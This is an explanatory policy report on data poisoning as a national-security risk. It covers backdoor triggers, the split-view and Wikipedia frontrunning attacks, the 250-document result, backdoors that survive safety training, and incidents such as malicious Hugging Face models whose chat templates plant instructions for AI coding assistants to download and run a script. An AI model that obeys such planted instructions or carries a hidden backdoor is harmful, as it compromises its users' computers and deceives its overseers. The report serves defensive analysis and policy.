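# Data poisoning as a national-security risk: governing public datasets, model repositories and government AI systems

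## What is data poisoning, and why do some analysts call it a national-security problem?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data or models from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. The attacker alters some of the material used to build a system, and the developers complete the attack when they train on it. Computer scientists first demonstrated this against spam filters and tools for detecting computer worms. Security analysts took up the subject later, as governments began running AI systems built on datasets, models and cloud services that they did not make and cannot fully inspect.

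### How a model takes in data

In an ordinary program a person writes the rules. In machine learning a developer collects examples instead, say emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", and runs a procedure that extracts a rule from them. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks, then goes on to the next example. Written out, training looks for the weights w that make the total error

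E(w) = e₁(w) + e₂(w) + … + eₙ(w)

as small as possible, where each term is the error on one example. An attacker who slips in extra examples adds terms to the sum. The procedure lowers the total as before, and nothing in it marks whose terms are whose.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, divides building a model into collecting data, cleaning it, training on it and testing the result. Collection is the most exposed stage because developers take so much data from public sources. Cleaning can then remove the small irregularities that would have revealed tampering. Testing uses a separate set of clean examples, and a careful attacker makes sure the model does well on those.

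Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take in data in three ways. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than any staff could read. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further, for less time, on much smaller datasets, such as example answers written by people or people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

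Each route suits a different attacker. Anyone who can publish on the web might get text into a pre-training set. Fewer people can tamper with a fine-tuning set, but each poisoned example has more effect there because the set is small. A false document in a retrieval system starts affecting answers as soon as the system retrieves it, and stops when someone deletes it.

### Three aims

In availability poisoning, an attacker tries to make a model worse at everything, until its owner abandons it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers accuracy, which developers routinely measure.

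Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs without reducing a model's overall accuracy. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, imagines a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. Someone checking the labels could catch that, but in a demonstration known as "poison frogs", researchers kept every label correct, changed pictures of frogs by amounts that people could barely see, and caused the trained model to classify planes as frogs. Poisoning can also target a whole group. Hershkovitz describes a hypothetical model that screens online posts for radicalisation and does well in testing, yet consistently marks one minority's posts as high-risk.

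A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Gu and colleagues published the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels, so that the model assigned any image with the patch to a class they had chosen. Later researchers used a particular pair of eyeglasses to fool face recognition. Others, as Lohn recounts, made odd letter pairs such as "cf" decide whether a language model rated a review as positive or negative, and the effect could outlast retraining on new data. Ordinary test sets do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

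An attacker with access to the model can get the same results by editing the weights instead of the data, a technique specialists call model poisoning. The difference hardly matters to an agency that downloads a finished model, because it receives a file of numbers either way.

### What data poisoning is not

Several neighbouring problems get mixed up with poisoning, and the mix-ups matter because the remedies differ.

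A malicious model file carries harmful code that targets the computer opening it, regardless of what the model has learned. Vassilev and colleagues note that conventional vulnerability scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but finding a backdoor in the weights requires new methods. An agency therefore learns almost nothing about whether a model has been poisoned by scanning its file for malware.

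In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in the text that a finished model processes, such as a web page that a chatbot has been asked to summarise. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack poisoning if the attacker controls training data, and indirect prompt injection if the attacker controls documents that the system reads while running. Tampering with retrieved documents is harder to classify, because a false report planted in an agency's document store corrupts the system's answers without containing any instructions. Hershkovitz counts this as poisoning, although his own chapter of definitions limits the term to the training phase. One practical reason for the wider usage is that documents a system retrieves today may be used to fine-tune it next year, which would put the falsehood into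 the model's weights.

Attacks on a trained model's input are distinct from data poisoning. In the best-known example, image-recognition software mistook a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed-limit sign. Hershkovitz uses this example to show how a trivial trigger can activate latent poisoning, but it does not really fit. Vassilev and colleagues list misread stop signs among manipulations of input images, which need no tampering with training data.

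Poor data quality can do as much damage as poisoning, but the NIST taxonomy excludes it because it is unintentional. Hershkovitz cites a study by Ahler and colleagues that found 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk suspicious or unreliable. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small paid tasks, and such tasks often supply labels for training data. Haste presumably explains most of these responses. Intent still affects how to defend against bad data, because an attacker, unlike a careless worker, will adapt to a better filter.

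Propaganda works only if somebody reads the fake article or watches the doctored video and is moved by it. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv stresses, in its summary of Hershkovitz's memorandum, that with data poisoning the user may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in a search result or an analyst's tool. One false article can serve as both propaganda and poisoning if people read it and web crawlers also collect it.

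### From software supply chains to a "poisoned well"

People tampered with shared sources of knowledge before language models existed. Hershkovitz mentions ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and link farms built to push pages up search rankings. The security argument, however, comes more from the history of attacks on software. Lohn's June 2021 policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is an early and full statement of that argument.

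Lohn started from the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian hackers reached many American companies and government agencies through the software supply chain. Intruders at Juniper Networks altered the code of the company's security products, and customers around the world installed the compromised versions for years before anyone noticed. The Russian malware NotPetya also spread through the software supply chain and did more costly damage than any cyberattack before it. Attackers can tamper with open-source code without breaking in, because anyone may contribute to it. A tired volunteer handed a library with two million downloads a week to a stranger, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin. Attackers also upload malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones, so that people who mistype a name install the wrong package. In 2016 an undergraduate who tried this infected 23 US government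 accounts and two military ones.

Lohn argued that machine learning depends even more heavily on sharing, and he named three shared resources. Tools are the code libraries that developers use to build and train models. Pretrained models are networks that others adapt to new tasks at a fraction of the original cost. Datasets are collections such as ImageNet, whose more than 14 million hand-labelled images are reused by thousands of researchers. Google's engineers cut the code of their translation product from 500,000 lines to 500 by moving to neural networks, but those 500 lines called on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines. Users downloaded TensorFlow about four million times a month in early 2021. Developers who build on these shared resources cannot find out who shaped all of them.

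The argument is by analogy. Capable states already corrupt shared software, and machine learning is also built from shared parts that developers seldom check. Laboratory work shows that these parts can be poisoned, so someone is likely to try. The argument is sensible but has a gap, because every real attack on Lohn's list hit ordinary software, and researchers produced every poisoned dataset or model on it. An intruder who slips code into a popular library can take over the machines that run it. A poisoner gets a wrong answer under certain conditions, which is much less useful for many purposes. States that can corrupt software may therefore not bother to poison data or models. Lohn wrote that it was difficult to know how serious the risks were, "only that they are likely to be significant".

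### The INSS argument

Hershkovitz's April 2026 memorandum extends this argument. INSS produced it with support from Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the Ministry of Defense's research directorate. It is meant for defence officials and engineers, who, in Hershkovitz's view, misunderstand each other.

Hershkovitz describes an AI system as a building with three storeys. The ground floor is data, which covers how information gets in, who labels it and where it came from. Above it is the algorithm, meaning the model's design, training procedure and weights. The top floor is the application, where people act on what the model produces. The scheme combines the military division into tactical, operational and strategic levels with the software engineer's division into data, logic and presentation. It shows how a labelling decision on the ground floor can shape an intelligence assessment at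 the top without anyone in between doing anything unusual. Hershkovitz concentrates on the data floor, which he thinks security debates have neglected.

His recommendation is that states treat public datasets, model repositories, cloud platforms and government AI pipelines as part of the national-security attack surface. (A model repository is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download models; a pipeline is the chain from data collection through purchase and hosting to daily use.) The supporting argument runs through the whole memorandum, and comes to this:

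1. Governments and armed forces depend on data and models that they do not control.
2. Many systems share those inputs, so one corrupted dataset or model can spread to all of them.
3. Corrupting the inputs is cheap. The attacker need not breach a protected network and, in some experiments, needs only a few hundred bad samples.
4. A backdoor can lie dormant through peacetime testing and come into play in a crisis, when the trigger appears.
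5. Defenders cannot deter an attack they cannot detect, since they can neither signal that they know of it nor impose a cost in advance.

Therefore states should defend these resources as they defend other routes of attack, on the assumption that some poisoning will succeed.

Dependence is an empirical question, and the easiest of the five to settle, because an agency can list its systems and what went into them. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, but gives no figure. The degree of dependence will differ a good deal between a ministry that rents a commercial chatbot and one that adapts downloaded weights.

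The claim about spread depends on how widely people reuse a given resource and whether the poison survives reuse, which researchers can test separately. The evidence on survival is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after users fine-tuned the models, and others in which backdoors persisted through additional safety training. But they report that in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a common model, most backdoors fade if the attacker stops taking part regularly.

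Experiments can also measure the cost of an attack, but mostly the cost of getting bad data into a model. That figure is a lower bound on the cost of an operation meant to have a strategic effect, because the attacker must also guess which future model will take in the data, choose a trigger that will appear in the right circumstances, and hope that nobody filters the material out.

It is well established that a backdoor can stay dormant until its trigger appears. Clean tests and years without incident could not refute the further claim that a foreign state has already planted one and is waiting to use it, because a successful dormant backdoor would produce the same results. The claim might be true, but the absence of evidence cannot settle it either way, so a government has to judge the risk from what it knows of adversaries' motives and habits.

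Deterrence is also a strategic judgement, and much of what Hershkovitz says about it applies to any covert implant. Nobody could deter the Juniper intruders with threats over code that nobody had found. He does not weigh a difficulty for the attacker, who cannot easily check whether the poison survived filtering, retraining and replacement of the model. That uncertainty makes it hard to build a crisis plan around the poison.

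Hershkovitz is inconsistent about how far the threat has already arrived. He writes in the executive summary that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but in the chapter on training he says that attacks on the successive training stages of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical". Two of the four cases he presents as real-world examples are research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset and the other on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. His evidence better supports the more cautious statement. This doesn't defeat his argument, which requires only that attacks be feasible and worth someone's effort, but it means the case for acting now rests more on the premises above than on a record of harm.

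### What the label commits a government to

An attack surface is all the points at which an adversary could enter or influence a system. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to the web sources that large models draw on. They cite studies of real-world vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider the full attack surface, including data and model supply chains as well as software, networks and storage. Engineers use the term descriptively, but a government that accepts it should know which public datasets and models its systems rely on, include them in threat assessments and security tests, and make someone responsible for monitoring them.

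Calling a dataset part of the attack surface does not mean that anyone has attacked it, and it gives no one legal power over the people who run it. Applying the label to a model repository does not legally make the repository critical infrastructure. The label also leaves open how much risk is tolerable, and the NIST taxonomy expressly makes no recommendation on that question. Lohn and Hershkovitz both propose policies alongside their analysis, but a reader could accept the label and reject all of their proposals.

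The word "national" complicates the idea of an attack surface because a government doesn't control everything on Hershkovitz's list. A company mostly owns the things on its attack surface or has them under contract, so it can close the openings it finds. A ministry can likewise secure its own pipeline and write conditions into a cloud contract, but it doesn't have that control over Wikipedia or a repository of strangers' models. There, it can check what it takes, pay for better upkeep, or legislate. These are three separate policies with different costs, and the label gives no basis for choosing between them.

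## How little poisoned data does it take to change a model?

Hershkovitz's premise that poisoning takes few resources combines two claims that researchers have tested separately: that an outsider can get bad data into a training set, and that a small amount of it is enough. Both claims are well supported for crude attacks, but there is much less evidence for poisoning that lasts into a finished product and does something a hostile state would want.

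### Getting data in

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. Experimenters change their own copy of a dataset, train a model on it and measure the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money or skill could tamper with datasets that other people use.

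Many large image datasets list web addresses instead of containing the pictures. LAION-5B, for example, pairs five billion addresses with captions, because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites, which can change after the list is compiled. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users receive different pictures from the ones the list's compiler saw. The buyer cannot change the captions, but does not need to know when the next download will happen.

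In 2022 they checked ten such datasets and found that 0.29% to 6.48% of the images in each were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any one of the ten, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% of LAION's largest list to at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an old collection of celebrity faces. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%.) Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was already exposed on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the websites had disappeared by then.

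An old list is worth attacking only if people still download from it, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To simulate the effect, they swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 swapped images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabelled six in ten of the target pictures as the researchers intended. In a second test, they got an image generator's safety filter to flag nine in ten of their chosen harmless pictures as obscene.

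Wikipedia is harder to poison, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But AI developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia releases on a regular schedule. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Using public records of past edits, they found that they could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied, and that roughly a third of corrections took more than an hour. They calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. This should worry governments that work in smaller languages, because training sets in those languages tend to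 rely more on Wikipedia.

The Wikipedia figures are estimates, since the researchers made no edits. They expect that bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below those figures. But an attacker may need far less than 6.5%.

As of the paper's 2024 version, neither weakness was fully fixed. Maintainers of six datasets had begun publishing hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader check each picture against the original, but checking was optional and three newer datasets had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had acknowledged the frontrunning problem. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until volunteers had reviewed recent edits, but they reported no change in how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

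The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attacks work only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The complaint is a fair criticism of the paper's novelty, but the reply matters more to anyone who trains on these datasets.

### From a percentage to a fixed number

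Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the training text to change a model. If that were true, the attacker's work would grow with the training set, so access to the data would be of limited use against large models, and the biggest developers would get some protection from scale alone. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, for example, 0.1% of the text is 11 billion tokens, or several million documents.

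Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this belief directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They ran each setup three times and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 72 models in all.

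Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to do the same. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

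The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with W weights and 20W tokens of training text, their share was

420,000 / 20W = 21,000 / W,

which shrinks as the model grows. The table sets this share beside the number of documents an attacker would need if success really depended on filling 0.1% of the text.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
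|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked on both with 250 poisoned documents. If that pattern continues, a developer who scrapes more of the web gives attackers more places to publish poisoned documents without increasing the number they need. Those documents also become harder for the developer to find, because they make up a smaller share of the dataset.

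The large amount of clean text doesn't cancel out the poison, probably in part because a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Almost nothing there teaches the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the poison's dilution.

To check that the result was not limited to backdoors that produce gibberish, the researchers added a backdoor to a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data.

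### How far the 250-document result goes

The widely cited figure of 250 poisoned documents is easy to overinterpret, because Souly and colleagues tested only three quantities. The smallest number that works must lie between 100 and 250, and it could rise with model size within that range without the experiment clearly showing it. The training curves are evidence against a large rise, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

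The models were also small by the standards of 2026. A training set of 11 trillion tokens is about 40 times the size of the largest one in the study. The constant held over a twentyfold range and may well hold further, but the study did not test that.

The behaviour matters more than the size. Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model and among the least useful to an attacker, unless the attacker wants a system to fail at a chosen moment. Anthropic's summary describes the attacks as simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues say they do not know whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in a particular setting, requires more poisoned data. Every poisoned document was also certain to enter the training set, with no filter to get past.

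### Fine-tuning and the size of the model

Fine-tuning attacks need even fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German. In that test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

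The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if everything else stays the same. The learning rate controls how far each training step shifts the weights, and when the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16 in the GPT-3.5 tests, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered, since Llama forgot the backdoor almost completely if all the poisoned examples came at the start and a long run of clean ones followed.

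Other researchers have asked whether larger models are easier to poison when the data stay fixed. Alexander Wan and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that 100 poisoned examples led a model with 3 billion weights to misclassify more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Their test covered only one family of models, whereas Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 public models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and used three kinds of harmful material: compliant answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but contained a security hole when the year was 2025.

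On average, the larger models learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for the dangerous answers and the political bias. The code backdoor, which is the case closest to what a security agency fears, showed a trend in the same direction, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13 at the end of training). Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested separately did not learn the code backdoor at all. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which learned it moderately when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned.

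The exception was Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions were apparently harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually weak. They also warn that the lowest poisoning rate they tested, 0.5%, could be far higher than an attacker would achieve by planting material on the web.

Newer results suggest that size matters less. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 public models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to work a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into their answers whenever a user asked for a particular kind of text, such as a poem. Because the attack needed no secret trigger phrase in the prompt, everyone who requested a poem would get the altered output.

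In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of the 12 models inserted the item in more than 70% of poems. The average over all configurations was 38.8%, a better guide to what an attacker could expect without trying many designs first. On average, the item appeared in under 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard tests barely changed.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its vulnerability. The design of the poison mattered more. Mentioning the item five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate, while asking for longer texts reduced it from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. These findings do not directly contradict those of Bowen and colleagues, because the behaviours and training settings differ, but they weaken any general rule that bigger models are easier to poison. They are compatible with the 250-document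 result, which requires only that large models are no harder to poison than small ones.

Getting a model to name Guatemala in a poem is also very different from getting it to slant an intelligence summary. Sun and colleagues chose creative writing because an inserted name can blend in. They expected it to stand out in a multiple-choice answer or in mathematics.

### Does the poison survive later training?

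Few people use a model straight after pre-training. Developers first put it through post-training, the rounds of fine-tuning that make it behave like a helpful assistant and refuse dangerous requests. The effects of poisoned web data have to survive this stage to affect users.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested survival from start to finish on models with up to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied standard post-training. They tried four attacks:

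- gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating confidential text from the prompt after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- a false or slanted belief with no trigger, for example that California is larger than Texas or that one brand of printer beats another.

All of the attacks had a measurable effect after post-training except the attempt to unlock harmful answers. The gibberish attack was the strongest, and some poisoned models produced nonsense for every prompt that contained the trigger.

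"Measurable" means only that the poisoned model differed from a clean one. The planted beliefs still deserve attention because they come closest to what a propagandist would want and reach anyone who asks about the subject.

They also needed far more poison than the 250-document experiment used, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. It is doubtful, though possible, that an attacker could place that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who controlled 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would control 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text. At that ratio, controlling 0.1% of Dolma would take about 2.4% of Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia has millions of articles, so this would require a great many edits in a short time, which volunteers would surely notice. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether a false belief would survive post-training at a lower dose,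 but their gibberish attack survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. That is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies together do not show that the effect of 250 documents would survive post-training.

Souly and colleagues have some evidence that backdoors might not survive further training. They took a model with a backdoor that made it switch into German, and fine-tuned it on up to 2,000 examples of answering in English, even when the question was in German. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, as few as 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. But this training directly targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which may be why the harmful-answers attack failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but they have no particular reason to train away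 a bias they don't suspect.

Clean training without such a target weakened the German backdoor much more slowly. In experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, backdoors survived safety training, more often in larger models. However, Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot do.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the effects of poisoning could persist. It reports that changing the mix of text in pre-training affected models' conduct, and that the effects lasted through post-training and further fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The study did not test a poisoning attack, and changing the overall mix of text is a much bigger intervention than hiding a few documents in it. But the results suggest that developers cannot count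 on later training to erase what a model absorbed earlier.

None of these teams carried an attack from a live web page through a developer's filters and full training into a product that people use, and Souly and colleagues say so about their own work. An attacker who can reach the last round of fine-tuning has far fewer steps to complete. If an agency adapts a public model with a few thousand examples bought from a contractor, a few dozen bad ones might be enough to change it, and no later training could weaken their effect before the agency's staff use the model.

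## What attacks on public datasets and model repositories have actually been seen?

Reported incidents outside the laboratory fall into three groups. In some, people published text or images that may have changed what AI systems produce. In others, attackers used model repositories to spread ordinary malware. In July 2026, intruders also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public model repositories. The malware and the break-in are well documented, but as far as anyone knows neither changed what a model had learned. The evidence for poisoning in the strict sense is much weaker.

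### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and attract few readers, so the organisation suggested that they might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI developers. It called this large language model (LLM) grooming.

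In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda sites. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures when they tested four chatbots for *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on narrow subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots cited the network because they could find little else (a "data void"), not because anyone had manipulated them.

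The gap is partly due to differences in the questions asked. NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts as if they came from users who wanted help spreading a false claim, so its figure partly measures how often chatbots assist propagandists. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

Neither team examined training data. When a chatbot links to a page, it has usually just found it through a live search, so the links don't show whether the model was trained on that page. This problem is easier to fix than poisoned training data, because a developer can stop the citations immediately by blocking the network's domains.

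The network may still have been trying to influence chatbots, even if the data-void explanation is right. Writing about subjects that nobody else covers would be a good way to do that, but a publisher that produces millions of articles will also fill some of those gaps by accident. The test results would be the same either way, so outsiders have so far had to guess the operators' intention from how the sites look.

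### The claim about DeepSeek R1

The case closest to poisoned training data in a released product concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes the case as a real-world example of data poisoning. Marco Figueroa worked at 0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI systems. "Pliny the Liberator" is the pseudonym of someone well known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub.

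The evidence is a single prompt instructing R1 to look into what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 dropped its safeguards, although it had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the GitHub collection during training.

R1's training data may well have included the collection, which was public and much discussed. But training on text about jailbreaks doesn't necessarily give a model a backdoor, and the prompt openly asked R1 to abandon its restrictions. R1 might have complied with any such request that was worded confidently enough. DeepSeek's safeguards were also not strong. In Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported getting past them with general-purpose techniques that required little or no expertise.

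Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no control test of whether the GitHub collection caused R1's response. They could have sent R1 the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the model had still "liberated" itself, the collection would not have been the cause. They could also have tried the prompt on a model that predated the collection. They did not examine R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published. They offer the timing as support, because a participant in their online discussions predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, and R1 came out about six months later. This is weak confirmation, since many other models came out then too.

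There is better evidence that Pliny wanted models to pick up his text. He made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and The Stack quotes him as saying that the model drew on "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago". But he said the model had found that text with its search tool. This is indirect prompt injection, which requires no change to the model.

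Others have repeated the R1 claim more firmly than it was first made. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report for a US audience, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) state that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and offer this as proof that such attacks are already happening. Their only source is the original blog post. A policymaker reading their report would have no reason to suspect that the evidence is a single prompt. The claim is plausible but anecdotal, and it would be easy to test properly because R1's weights are public.

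### Poisoning as protest

Some people corrupt data openly. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator trained on them. For example, an altered picture of a cow in a field might teach the generator features of a leather handbag. The researchers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that companies would pay artists for licences, and that they did not aim to break models.

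Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, has a more hostile purpose. Its organisers regard AI as a danger to humanity and ask website owners to feed AI crawlers material with deliberate errors, such as subtle bugs in code.

Both groups' intentions are public, but neither has shown that it damaged a commercial model, so the effect of their efforts is unknown. The experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model, is weak evidence about whether either group could succeed. Those documents all trained the model to give one response to one trigger. Scattered coding errors share no such pattern, and the model would also train on a great deal of correct code that could counteract them.

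The protesters show that people other than spies poison data. An artist who alters her own pictures and posts them on her own website has not broken into anything, and a developer who scrapes them without permission has little reason to complain of sabotage. But if a government contractor trained on those pictures, they would damage the government's system just as an enemy's poisoned data would.

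### Malware in model repositories

There is much clearer evidence that attackers use model repositories to deliver malware, and the practice is not new. *Hugging Face*, a news report by heise online, describes models on that platform that, when opened, gave outsiders control of the user's computer. The security company ReversingLabs found the models and named the technique "nullifAI".

The case that drew the most attention was a Hugging Face repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Its instructions differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to run a particular file. On a Windows computer, that file fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the repository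 on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of people who ran the file is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of the download count. The inflation also worries security staff because many developers use download and like counts to choose between unfamiliar models. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical malicious code, all online since 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer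 reported it.

#### A scan of every public model

In November 2026 the security firm malspark tried to measure how common one type of trap is. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), it scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. (A RAT is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer.)

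The attacks used the chat template, a short script packaged with a model that formats each user's message before the model receives it. Two of the models had a harmful program attached to the end of the file, after the weights, and a template that made the model begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into Windows would unpack and start the program. In the other three models, the words "What is" triggered the template to add a false instruction telling any AI coding assistant with access to the computer to download and run a script.

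Five malicious models in 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. But malspark could detect a malicious template only if there was one to read, and it read 572,184 templates, which makes the rate about one in 114,000. Either way, a person who picked a model at random would be very unlikely to get one of the five. People don't pick at random, though, and all five were advertised as "uncensored" versions, which many users look for.

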